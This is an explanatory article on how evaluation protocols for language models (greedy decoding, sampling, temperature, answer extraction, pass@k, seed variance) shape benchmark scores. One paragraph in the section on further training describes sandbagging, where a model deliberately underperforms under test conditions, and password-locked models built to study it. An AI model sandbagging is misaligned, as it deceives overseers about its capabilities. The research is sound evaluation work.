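# How a single greedy attempt can understate what a fixed language model can do

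## How a language model is run and scored in a test

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and then leave unchanged while people use the model. Developers, researchers and governments test what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and reporting the percentage it gets right.

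That percentage depends on the protocol as well as the weights. The protocol is the set of decisions about how to word the question, how to turn the model's probabilities into text, how many attempts to allow, how long each attempt may run, and how to find the answer in the resulting text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation" in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A fixed model is one whose weights do not change between the runs being compared, so any difference in its score comes from the protocol or from chance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, that a claim about a model's capabilities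 that leaves out the set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### From probabilities to text

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress the distinction between model and decoder in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run. Under controlled conditions, the model computes the same probabilities every time for the same text, and randomness enters only if the decoder draws from them.

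In an invented example, a model is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and assigns probability to only four next tokens: Sydney 0.50, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it produces Sydney on every run, even though the right answer, Canberra, has a probability of 0.30.

Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The computer lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that Sydney covers 0 to 0.50 and Canberra covers 0.50 to 0.80. It then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose range contains it. A draw of 0.62 gives Canberra. Over many runs, the right answer appears about three times in ten.

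Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If z is a token's raw score, its probability at temperature T is

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

which amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one again. For the Australian prompt this gives:

| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
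|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |

Sydney remains the most probable token at every temperature, because temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps a set number of the most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a set total.

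Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so in a longer answer it can miss the most probable text. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, while another opening word has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the second opening leads to a text with probability 0.36. When a model writes several lines of reasoning before its answer, greedy decoding follows only one reasoning path, and its answer may not be the one that most of the possible paths lead to.

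### One question from prompt to score

Here is an invented test item: "An object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 3 m/s. What is its kinetic energy? (A) 3 J (B) 6 J (C) 9 J (D) 18 J". The answer in the key is C.

The tester first builds a prompt around the test question. A zero-shot prompt asks the question without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), few-shot prompting dates from a time when language models worked only as a kind of autocomplete, and people got answers from them by writing a row of examples followed by an incomplete phrase. The tester also decides whether to ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning text the model writes before its final answer. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of some 12,000 questions with up to ten options each,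 used five worked examples with written-out reasoning, except for two Gemini models, which got no examples. A single results table can therefore include scores from more than one protocol.

The model then generates text using the decoding method and token limit set by the protocol. If the limit cuts the text off before the letter appears, there is no answer to score. Many newer models reason before answering without being asked, and for these the tester also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much they write. Suppose the model writes, "Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so half of 2 times 9, which is 9 J. The answer is (C)."

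To find the letter in the model's response, the MMLU-Pro script first searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it tries a second pattern built around "Answer:", and if that fails too, it picks an option at random. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead marks a response without the required pattern as incorrect, according to AISI's *Scorers*. If the model stops at "which is 9 J" without naming an option, its physics is right, but it has a one-in-four chance of a point under the random rule and none under Inspect's pattern rule.

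Some tests skip the writing altogether. The program attaches each option to the question in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens:

log P(option | question) = Σⱼ log p(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens of the option).

The option with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this procedure in detail. Longer options tend to lose because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one, so testers often correct for length. They must also decide whether to score only the option's letter or the full text of the answer. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which closed models do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, therefore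 ranks options by probability for models with public weights but uses generated text for closed models, so the two groups were tested somewhat differently.

Once the script has a letter, it gives the response 1 if the letter matches the key, in this case C, and 0 otherwise. The software then combines the scores, and the default method differs between programs. *Scoring & Metrics*, the manual of the widely used test program lm-evaluation-harness, describes three steps: score each response, reduce repeated attempts at a question to one number, and average over questions. The program runs each question once unless the tester changes the setting, as its *Task Configuration Reference* shows. Even if the tester asks for more runs, only the first counts by default. Inspect, another test program, averages all attempts by default, according to its *Best Practices for Evaluations*. So a tester who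 requests five runs in each program and changes nothing else gets the score of a single attempt from lm-evaluation-harness and a five-run average from Inspect.

### Why a single greedy zero-shot attempt became common

Cost is the plainest reason to limit attempts and worked examples. Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, and examples add to the cost by lengthening every prompt. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, observe that most evaluations use a single output per question, which they attribute mainly to the expense of running and grading models.

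Greedy decoding makes a result only approximately repeatable. It involves no random draw, so a second laboratory using the same weights and prompt should in principle get the same text. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because a provider's servers process requests in batches. Batching can slightly alter the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows may change too.

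Song and colleagues note that testers prefer greedy decoding for mathematics and coding because it seems a fair way to compare models. A zero-shot prompt serves the same purpose because nobody has to choose examples or defend the choice. Testers have also had few agreed alternatives. As late as January 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in its announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

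These are decent reasons, and they may be enough for ranking models with little effort. They are weaker when the tester wants to know what one particular model can do. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a tester who uses the same prompt for both gets a tidy comparison but learns little about the second model.

### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means bringing out what a trained model can already do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and then choosing among them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts such techniques into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (a program around the model that organises its steps),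 solution selection and data generation.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a fixed model's score under one stated protocol and its score under a better one. With w for the weights and S for the score on a given set of questions,

gap = S(w, protocol 2) − S(w, protocol 1).

A claim such as "this model has an elicitation gap of ten points" means little unless it includes both protocols being compared. The gap also doesn't measure the distance to a model's true ceiling, because nobody knows the best possible protocol, and a third one may produce a higher score than either.

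It also matters which part of the protocol changed. If the second run uses a more forgiving script to find the answer letter, the score can rise even if the model's answers are no better. The first script was discarding correct work, so the rise reflects a change in measurement rather than better reasoning. Testers make a different error when they search for the better protocol on the same questions that supply the final score. If they try thirty prompts on a hundred questions, one of them will look good partly by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises testers to tune on one set of questions and report on another.

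### Four accuracies that look alike

A report may use "accuracy" to mean any of four quantities, and much of the disagreement about how far a greedy attempt understates what a model can do comes from confusing them.

Greedy accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in its one greedy attempt. The average accuracy of one sampled attempt is what a user can expect from a single random draw, and testers estimate it by averaging over many samples. Accuracy after a selection rule is the share of questions answered correctly when a procedure picks one answer from several attempts without using the answer key. The best-known procedure is majority voting, or self-consistency, which picks the most frequent answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which for independent attempts equals one minus the chance that all k fail. It is equivalent to accuracy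 under oracle selection, where someone with the answer key picks out a correct attempt if there is one, and ordinary users don't have that help.

An invented test of four questions shows how much the scores from greedy and sampled attempts can differ. Question 1 is "What is the capital of Australia?" Question 2 needs several lines of reasoning, and the greedy attempt happens to contain a mistake that most sampled attempts avoid. On questions 3 and 4, the greedy attempt is right, and the wrong sampled attempts are spread across several options.

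| Question | Chance that one sampled attempt is right | Greedy attempt | Majority vote over very many samples | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | wrong | wrong | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.60 | wrong | right | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.50 | right | right | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | right | right | 0.97 |
| Score | 47.5% | 50% | 75% | 94% |

The model is the same in every column. Voting helps on question 2, where the right answer is the most common one, but not on question 1, where Sydney outnumbers Canberra however many samples the tester takes. Question 1 still earns most of a point under pass@5, even though a user looking at those five answers would typically see two or three Sydneys and one or two Canberras, with no way to tell which was right.

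Voting scores 25 points higher than the greedy attempt, and pass@5 scores 44 points higher. Someone who doesn't already have the answers can get only the 25-point gain. Both figures can come from the same log files. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows how a tester can run five attempts per question, have Inspect compute both their mean and pass@5, and report either as the headline result.

### Further training and deliberate underperformance

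Further training can raise a greedy score too, but it changes the weights, so the comparison no longer involves a fixed model. This distinction is easy to miss because "elicitation" and "enhancement" often cover both further training and methods that leave the weights unchanged. Davidson and colleagues, for example, use "enhancement" both for better prompts and for fine-tuning a system (training it further) to use a web browser. A higher score alone doesn't show whether a retrained model has acquired something new or has merely become more likely to produce what it could produce before.

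Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to distinguish from an ordinary elicitation gap. In both cases the weights are fixed, the model scores below its ability, and a change of prompt may raise the score. An ordinary gap comes from a poor protocol, whereas a sandbagging model has learned to give worse answers under certain conditions, such as those of a test. To get around this problem, the experiments in *The Elicitation Game* use language models trained to conceal a capability until the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know what the password unlocks, they can check how much of it an elicitation technique recovers without the password. A model straight from its developer has no such reference point, and a higher score after a change of protocol is not by itself evidence that the model had been holding back.

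## Greedy decoding compared with sampling

Suppose a model can open its answer to a mathematics question in three ways. One opening has probability 0.40 and leads to the right answer 10% of the time. The other two have probability 0.30 each and lead there 90% of the time. Greedy decoding takes the opening with probability 0.40. Nearly everything that follows from it is wrong, so the greedy attempt fails, and it fails again on every rerun. A single sample is right with probability

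0.40 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.58.

Now swap the 10% and the 90%. Greedy decoding succeeds, and a sample is right with probability

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.42.

Greedy decoding makes the same choice in both cases, because it compares how probable the openings are and ignores how often they lead to a right answer. (The example simplifies a little. After the opening, greedy decoding still has many tokens to pick, and its path could turn out to be one of the rare exceptions.)

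In real models, the probability of an answer's first token can be only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer grade-school math word problems from GSM8K, starting with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn and continuing as usual. Its answers were correct 87.69% of the time when they began with the most probable token, which had an average probability of 0.653, and 85.41% of the time when they began with the twentieth, whose probability was about 50,000 times lower (0.000013).

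The opening can matter more in a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B-Base start every answer with the word "Alright". Its average accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. They took the word from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. That version started nearly every answer with "Alright". A tester with only the base model would have had no particular reason to try that word.

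### The greedy attempt and the average sample

Song and colleagues asked in 2024 which of the two invented cases is more typical, and published the work at the NAACL conference in 2025. They ran GPT-4-Turbo and a range of smaller open models on seven benchmarks. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and then 16 to 128 times by sampling at temperature 1.0, with no top-p limit. Some of their results for GSM8K and for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, look like this:

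| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, average sample | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5% | 83.8% | 89.6% | 84.1% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 85.4% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6% | 64.4% | 58.5% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 45.9% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

Greedy decoding beat the average sample for every model on both benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the two methods were within three points of each other. The main exception was AlpacaEval 2, in which another model judges responses to mostly simple, open-ended requests. Sampling did slightly better there for six of the seven models in the main comparison.

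The large gaps on programming make sense because sampling at temperature 1.0 carries a small risk of an unlucky draw at every token, and a single bad token can break a program. If that risk is 0.2% per token, a 150-token program has a probability of 0.998¹⁵⁰, or about 74%, of containing no unlucky draws. Greedy decoding avoids this risk because it always picks the most probable token.

Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 without a top-p limit, which makes exact work harder. Many people sample at 0.6 or 0.7 and cut off improbable tokens. The finding that greedy decoding usually beats sampling is therefore limited to unrestricted sampling.

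Song and colleagues present one math problem as a success for greedy decoding. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the price works out at more than $10 per class attended. He can miss four, because six classes for $60 cost exactly $10 each. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got this right with greedy decoding and wrong in 89% of 128 samples. But in the greedy response, the model calculates that each class costs $6, then subtracts this 6 from 10 and calls the result a number of classes. The reasoning is nonsense and the model was lucky, but a test that scores only the final answer from a single greedy attempt would count this question as solved.

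A model's best sample can also be much better than its average one. When Song and colleagues used the answer key to pick from several samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct outperformed GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, HumanEval and a multiple-choice test. It also did so on GSM8K when a reward model, a separate model that rates answers, chose among just eight samples. However, the reward model did much worse than the answer key, and its ratings add to what Llama can do alone.

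### Reasoning models and repetition loops

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens long. Greedy decoding is particularly prone to getting stuck in a loop in such long outputs. Once a passage has repeated a few times, another repetition can become the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding then chooses it every time, and the model repeats the passage until it hits the token limit. Sampling can escape by choosing a less probable continuation. If each pass has a 5% chance of leaving the loop, a sampled run has a 92% chance of escaping within 50 passes.

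In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored 61.7% on a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% with sampling at temperature 0.6. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 12.7% to 31.5%. The paper attributes both differences to loops and length limits. It also shows that an unfinished response can easily be mistaken for a failure to reason. Reinforcement learning seemed to improve the DeepSeek model by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but when the researchers forced an answer from every response that reached the length limit, the trained model was between 0.9 points worse and 1.5 points better than the original.

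A second comparison, *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), counted loops directly in versions of Qwen3 with weights compressed to two bits each. For the 32-billion-parameter version, switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, cut the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0%, and shortened the average response from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. Compression had damaged the 8-billion-parameter version too badly for the change of temperature to help. Its accuracy stayed at 16–17%, and almost all its responses looped under both settings.

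Developers' advice fits these results. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. *DoubtLess* (2026) reports that the recommended settings for Qwen3's thinking mode are temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can ignore this advice and decode greedily, but users of a company's API can change only the settings it exposes, so greedy decoding may be unavailable if temperature is not among them.

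Newer models do not always do better with sampling. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether Phi-4 could turn nested expressions into text and back without errors. Accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1.0. It fell most on the most deeply nested expressions, as expected if each extra step adds another chance to sample an error.

Some reported differences are too small to mean anything. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found 49 right answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. The paper suggests that some randomness can help even with mathematics, but its evidence is one extra right answer, and chance alone could easily change the total by five or six.

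### Branching on the first token

If the most probable opening can be a bad one, an obvious remedy is to try several. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, did this with base models, giving them only the question and the letter "A" for answer, with no request to reason. Their method, CoT-decoding, has three steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens.
2. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete responses.
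3. Find the final answer in each response, measure how confident the model was while writing it, and keep the most confident one.

The confidence measure is the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token)].

One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large immediately answered "$60.00", with a confidence gap of 0.029. The tenth opening began "We can calculate", and the model then worked through the sum and reached the correct answer, $64, with a gap of 0.994. Several other openings also led to $60, so a majority vote would have got this question wrong.

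Wang and Zhou tested keeping the response with the highest overall probability. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, this scored 37%, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for the confidence gap. Total probability favours short texts, as it does with multiple-choice options, so it favours responses that state an answer immediately over those that work it out first.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, later reran the method on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which Wang and Zhou had also tested, and on models they had not, such as Llama-3.1-8B. The GSM8K results from both papers show the same order of methods throughout:

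| Source and model | Greedy | One sample, temperature 0.7 | Vote over ten samples | First-token branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhou, Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Wang and Zhou, PaLM-2 Large | 34.8% | not given | 40.6% | 63.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| Luo and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 11.6% | 7.9% | 17.2% | 25.4% |
| Luo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 13.1% | 28.5% | 36.3% |

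The effect replicates and is large. A single sample does worse than greedy decoding in every row that has results for both, even though much better answers follow less probable openings. Ordinary sampling rarely produces those answers because these models assign a high probability to answering immediately.

The gains depend on the task, however. Both papers tested whether models could judge if sentences about sport are plausible, and branching made almost no difference to PaLM-2 Large (58.8% with greedy decoding, 58.0% with branching) or Llama-3.1-8B (51.6% and 51.0%). Wang and Zhou also found that correct reasoning paths became hard to find once a problem needed three or more steps. With a plain request to reason step by step, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% on GSM8K in a single attempt, well above its score when branching with ten attempts.

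Much of the benefit came from getting the model to reason at all, so a model that already reasons has less to gain. Instruction training reduced the improvement for Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 15.2 points to 7.0. Kim and No's results are consistent with this, since accuracy was about the same across 20 openings and the choice of opening hardly mattered. The method is mainly evidence about base models, whose greedy score can be less than half the score the same weights reach from another first word.

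### Sharpening whole answers

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the probabilities of complete texts instead. If p(x) is the probability of a whole text x, their method, power sampling, aims to draw texts in proportion to

p(x)^α, with α = 4 in the main experiments.

The two operations sound alike, and Karan and Du note that people often take them to be the same. The earlier example of two opening words shows the difference. One opening had probability 0.6 and two continuations of 0.5 each, giving two texts with probability 0.30. The other had probability 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9, giving a text with probability 0.36 (and a leftover text with 0.04). At temperature 1/4, the chance of choosing the second opening is

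0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.16.

Under power sampling with α = 4 it is

(0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴) / (0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴ + 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴) ≈ 0.51.

With no sharpening it was 0.40. Lowering the temperature therefore moves the model away from the most probable text, while power sampling moves the model towards that text.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for real answers, because that would mean adding up over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical technique. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block, and compares the new version x′ with the old version x. It accepts the new version with probability

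min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]},

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. In effect it always accepts a clear improvement in probability and sometimes accepts a worse version, which keeps it from getting stuck. After ten such attempts the model writes the next block. The procedure uses no answer key and no training. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as a normal run.

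On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, power sampling scored 57.3%, ahead of the trained version's 53.7%. But the 49.6% on MATH-500 comes from sampling at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to 1/4 raised the score to 69.0%. That change requires no extra computation and accounts for about 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH-500, while power sampling added about six more.

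Some later work has made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several texts in parallel. It matches or beats the original method on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and runs 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain, since rewriting a passage is wasted effort if the model would produce the same text again.

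Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether the sharpened distribution is what helps. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, they show that the samplers do not get close to that distribution within a realistic compute budget. They then tried a much cruder method that runs 16 low-temperature attempts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, this scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. When they trained the same base model to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully, it collapsed into overly short answers. Wang and Zhou found the same bias towards short texts when they ranked responses by total probability.

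Zhang and colleagues included greedy decoding, which Karan and Du's main comparison leaves out. Their figures for two base models, with sampling at temperature 0.6, are:

| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Average sample | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
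| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

Power sampling helps a little on the easier benchmark and gives no reliable gain on the harder one. On AIME it also nearly doubled both the share of responses that ended in repetition and the share with no final answer, which rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The AIME figures are somewhat uncertain because each year has only 30 problems and the greedy score comes from one run. The 4B model's greedy lead over the average sample in 2024 is two problems. Still, testers so far have little reason to use nine times the tokens to find out what a model can do on hard mathematics.

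### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

Batching can make two greedy runs differ by changing the order in which numbers are added. The order can affect the sum because computers round the result of each operation to limited precision. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

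Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the split can depend on how many requests they are handling together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". Suppose "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference from a different split can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then writes "butter" and continues from there. The same model can therefore respond differently to the same prompt because of other customers' requests.

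Most such differences don't change which token is chosen, because the leading token usually leads by more than a rounding error. But a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens has 10,000 chances for a near-tie. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy differed by double-digit percentages between supposedly identical runs at temperature 0. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the arithmetic regardless of batch size, as the company Thinking Machines Lab has demonstrated, though this slows the model somewhat.

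### How far scores move with seeds and settings

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's scores change when only the evaluation set-up changes. They tested nine small reasoning models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another competition) and MATH-500, varying one part of the set-up at a time.

Changing only the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME and up to 13 on AMC. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Running the same model with the same settings on five computing clusters produced AIME scores that differed by up to 8 points.

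The small size of these tests explains much of this. One problem on AIME is worth 3.3 points. For DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points on AIME and only 0.3 on MATH-500. Variation as large as that on AIME can be mistaken for progress. OpenRS's developers had reported that their retrained models gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over repeated runs, they found no statistically significant improvement. One of the models scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 28.7% for the original.

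Higher temperatures generally gave these reasoning models better peak accuracy but less stable scores, which agrees with the evidence on loops. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model. The published evaluations they surveyed varied widely in method. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs at temperature 0.6, while another model, LIMO, was evaluated with a single run at temperature 0.

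A single greedy run has no seeds to vary, so it shows no spread and can look more precise than it is. On 30 problems, a slightly different prompt or a different computer could easily turn one or two greedy answers from right to wrong, and a reader couldn't tell that from a single score.

### The case against deterministic evaluation

Joshi and colleagues go much further and claim that deterministic inference, where the same prompt always gets the same output, is "systematically misleading". They argue that it underestimates both what models can do and how fragile they are, hides abilities that emerge as models grow, weakens methods that rely on several reasoning paths, and misses rare but dangerous outputs.

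Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% on HumanEval with greedy decoding and 31.8% in the average sample, so the greedy score greatly overstates what a user sampling at temperature 1.0 would get. These results fit the claim that greedy decoding understates a model's ability only if "ability" means what the model can produce at least once in many attempts, or what a good selection method can find among them. Both are legitimate measures, but they differ from average accuracy. For reasoning models that loop, greedy decoding understates average accuracy as well.

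Emergent abilities can still show up under greedy decoding. When Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2 on GSM8K, scores rose with model size under both methods, from 31.7% to 63.1% to 83.5% with greedy decoding and from 14.3% to 36.5% to 72.0% on average with sampling. A greedy test could still miss an ability at an early stage, when the model succeeds in only one attempt out of ten and its greedy answer is wrong.

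Joshi and colleagues make a stronger case about fragility and danger. The model answers the karate question correctly in a greedy run although 89% of samples fail, so the greedy result doesn't show how unreliable the model is. The problem is worse with harmful outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 1,000 samples, a greedy test will almost certainly never show it, but a service that handles the prompt a million times will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. A high greedy score is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe from rare harmful outputs.

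Joshi and colleagues distinguish randomness in the decoder from accidental rounding differences, but their argument about reasoning methods blurs the two. Voting over several answers does need varied samples, since ten identical greedy attempts are no better than one. But a program with a fixed seed and a fixed order of arithmetic can produce ten different samples and reproduce all ten exactly the next day. The engineering they object to removes the rounding differences without affecting sampling, so a tester can get repeatable results and still look at the whole range of what a model produces.

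## What repeated attempts show and what they exaggerate

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. Running the model only k times gives a single yes or no per question, which a rerun can easily change. Testers therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random group of k of those attempts would contain at least one correct answer.

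There are C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only wrong attempts. The estimate for one question is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. With n = 10 attempts, c = 3 correct and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five. Seven attempts were wrong, so 21 of the groups contain nothing but wrong answers, and the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

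A more obvious formula treats the observed success rate as the true one and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 0.83 for the same data. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects this formula as too noisy. It is also too low on average. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and it is tested with two attempts. Both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The obvious formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75, the true value. The counting formula is unbiased because any k of the n attempts are also k independent draws.

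The counting formula comes from the 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which is about code-writing agents, stresses that the formula only works if the attempts are independent. It criticises people who apply the formula to the test cases of a single program, because those tests all check the same attempt.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When k equals n, the formula returns 1 if at least one attempt was right and 0 otherwise, so one lucky sample can raise a question's score from 0 to 1. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings of models become unstable as k approaches n. To reduce this noise, QuestA makes at least twice as many attempts as k.

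### Equal averages and blind guesses

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, describe two imaginary models that both score 50% on a single sampled attempt. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each question, while Model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. With ten attempts, A solves a question with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, so its pass@10 is 99.9%, while B's stays at 50%. The single-attempt average doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to run a second attempt, because it could help on any of A's questions but on none of B's.

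Pass@k also rewards guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. With ten options, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. So on a four-option test, a guesser who knows none of the answers would score about 94% under pass@10, while model B, which answers half the questions correctly without guessing, would score 50%. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

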